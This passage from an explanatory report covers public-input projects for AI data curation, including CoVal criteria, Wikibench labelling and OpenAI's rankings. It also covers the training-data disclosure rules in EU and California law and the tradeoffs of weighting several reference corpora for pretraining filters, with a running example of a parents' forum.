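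The same participants also contributed to a dataset that is closer to reward data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts on contested subjects. Participants rated criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. The full version keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that conflict. The core version usually keeps the four highest-rated criteria that are compatible.

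In a follow-up with 982 people, the higher-scoring answer won a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs. A developer could use these criteria as a reward, as others have used checklists, but OpenAI presents them as a way to measure models.

The core version is a summary, and it omits some of what participants wanted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to include the Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version includes neither request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

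Only *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a tool for Wikipedia's editors, put a community in charge of selecting data. Twelve editors chose 757 edits to articles and labeled each as damaging or not. They discussed disagreements, refined the definitions, decided which edits belonged in the set and wrote its data statement. The researchers then used the set to compare two programs that detect vandalism. The older program ranked a damaging edit above a harmless one 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for its intended replacement.

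The developers had reached the opposite conclusion because they tested the programs against records of which edits other users had undone. People undo edits for many reasons. In one case, vandals repeatedly undid an edit that repaired their damage, and the newer program flagged the repair. Twelve volunteers can't represent all Wikipedia editors, but five other editors who relabelled disputed cases mostly preferred the Wikibench labels to those from an earlier system.

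| Project | What participants decided | What their input changed |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Principles for a chatbot | The constitution used in later training |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Rankings of ready-made answers | The written Model Spec, after internal review |
| Hitzig and colleagues | Criteria for judging answers | A public dataset for measuring models |
| Kuo and colleagues | Which items to include and how to label them | A test set for comparing programs |

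None of these projects let anyone choose exemplars for a pretraining filter, but Wikibench suggests an indirect way to do it. Developers pick exemplar sets by their test results, so a community that writes a test can influence which set they choose. The parents' forum could write questions about feeding and schools, and a developer could add them to the tests it uses to compare filters.

### The law in December 2026

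The European Union and California both require developers to publish information about training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what makers of general-purpose AI models must disclose under the AI Act. California's requirement is in Assembly Bill 2013, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). Neither the template nor the bill mentions reference corpora, so the table gives one interpretation of their general wording.

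| Question | European summary | California's act |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer name its reference corpus? | Apparently not, if the corpus only scored other text | Arguable |
| Must it describe its quality filter? | Only the "general approach" to choosing part of a large public dataset | Whether it cleaned or processed data, and why |
| Must it describe preference data? | A narrative description of human-labelled data, and information on models that generated data | Sources and types of labels, in summary |
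| Can anyone object to the choice? | No | No |

The European summary covers every stage from pretraining to alignment, but only the content the model trained on. Its section on removing illegal material explicitly excludes "data selection practices", such as those meant to make a model more capable. Its section on AI-generated data excludes the use of models to clean or enrich data, so a developer probably doesn't have to name a model that only graded web pages. The European Commission says it deliberately protected the details of how companies curate their data.

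The summary must list the top 10 percent of the internet domains a developer scraped, by amount of content. A small forum would rarely appear there, and its owners couldn't tell from its absence whether the developer had filtered it out or had never visited it. The European Commission recommends that developers answer copyright holders who ask whether their sites were used, but this is voluntary.

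The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force delay many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems and enlarge the AI Office's role. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that the political agreement behind those amendments did not change the timetable for these summaries.

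The Commission can act on complaints, as Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes. The parents could therefore use the summary rules to complain that a summary is incomplete, but not that the developer chose the wrong exemplars.

California's wording may reach further because it requires a summary of the datasets "used in the development" of a system, and a developer uses a reference corpus in development. But the same section introduces the summary as documentation of the data used to train the system, which a company could read as excluding texts that only trained a filter. One of the section's 12 items covers cleaning and processing, including the purpose, but a developer might satisfy it by writing "We removed low-quality text."

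The legislature considered requiring a description of each dataset before settling on a "high-level summary". The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup infers that lawmakers thought a company's choice of datasets might be proprietary. The disclosures so far are broad. OpenAI's, for example, groups its data into categories such as public material, partners' data and synthetic data, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

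The act may not survive in its present form. Elon Musk's company xAI argues that the act violates the First Amendment, and in November 2026 it asked a federal appeals court to block enforcement against it during the case. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty still applied. California defends the summaries as a way for people to compare products and judge where the products' biases come from, which helps someone choosing a chatbot more than someone whose pages a filter has dropped.

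### Alternatives to a single standard

A developer could use several reference corpora instead of relying on one standard, and publish the weight of each. Readers can learn little from the weights without knowing the rule for combining the corpora. In the earlier example, the web has 50 encyclopedic pages, 150 news pages, 400 advice pages and 400 spam pages. The developer might combine the mostly encyclopedic reference corpus A with a new one made only of advice, give each a weight of one half, and keep 200 pages.

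| Rule | Encyclopedic | News | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each corpus fills half the places | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Rank pages by the average of the two density ratios | 50 | 0 | 150 |

Under the second rule, encyclopedic pages have an average ratio of 6, advice pages about 1.4 and news pages 1, so news disappears. The first rule is easier to challenge because anyone can understand that advice gets half the places and argue that it should get a third.

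Adding a corpus might lower test scores, but when two exemplar sets perform about equally well, a developer could give weight to both with little apparent loss in performance. If scores do fall, the developer has to decide whether slightly worse results on science questions matter more than better advice for parents.

Separate exemplar sets for different uses or audiences, such as PARED's sets for adults and children, are more practical later in training, because pretraining a separate base model for each audience would multiply the cost. The prompting method of Mahbub and colleagues requires no training, but it needs a capable model. With the smallest Olmo 3 model, the inferred examples made results worse on three of four tests. The method also treats the most common answer in a country as that country's answer, so a Nigerian who disagrees with most Nigerians gets a model fitted to the majority.

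User choice would let people pick a different set of defaults. OpenAI mentions offering several sets, each with a different outlook, as possible future work. Users can already adjust a model's tone or give it standing instructions, but no setting restores text that a filter removed before training. User choice also leaves out people who are affected by the system but never use it. Ziems and colleagues give the example of patients whose doctor uses a model to take notes.

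### Representation, capture and cost

Every public-input project has to decide who counts as the public. Huang and colleagues excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, because an earlier trial without that screening had produced poor data. Their survey company also couldn't balance the sample by race. OpenAI's participants had to read English. Ziems and colleagues say there is no formula for choosing among the people a system affects indirectly, but suggest considering who is most likely to be harmed and who has the least say in its design.

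Random samples are hard for an organised group to capture, but they miss small communities. If one adult in 5,000 has a child with the disorder, a sample of 1,000 has less than a one in five chance of including any of these parents. An open complaints procedure would let the parents take part, but also companies that sell them supplements, which may have more time and money to spend on it. One compromise is to let affected groups nominate exemplars and present evidence, and have a random sample of the public decide how much weight each nomination gets. None of the four projects tested this.

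Having people review every page in a training corpus would be too expensive. Kuo and colleagues offered each editor up to $150, or about $2.40 for each of the 757 edits, not counting the researchers' time. At that rate, labelling a billion web pages would cost $2.4 billion. Labelling 200,000 exemplars, the number used in DataComp-LM, would cost about $480,000, though whole documents take longer to judge than edits. A large developer could afford that, and a university team could afford to label a few thousand exemplars.

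The parents may not want their posts in a training set at all. They wrote about their children's health for one another, and Ziems and colleagues point out that many people whose writing ends up in pretraining data don't know it is there. European law is more useful to them here, since copyright holders can reserve their rights against text and data mining, and developers must describe how they respect those reservations. The law does not give writers a way to have their work included.

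Parents who keep their posts out of the training data can still influence what goes into it. With their permission, a developer could use some of the posts only as exemplars, to find similar advice elsewhere, and then delete them. If the parents would rather keep the forum private, they could write a few hundred sample answers to use instead.
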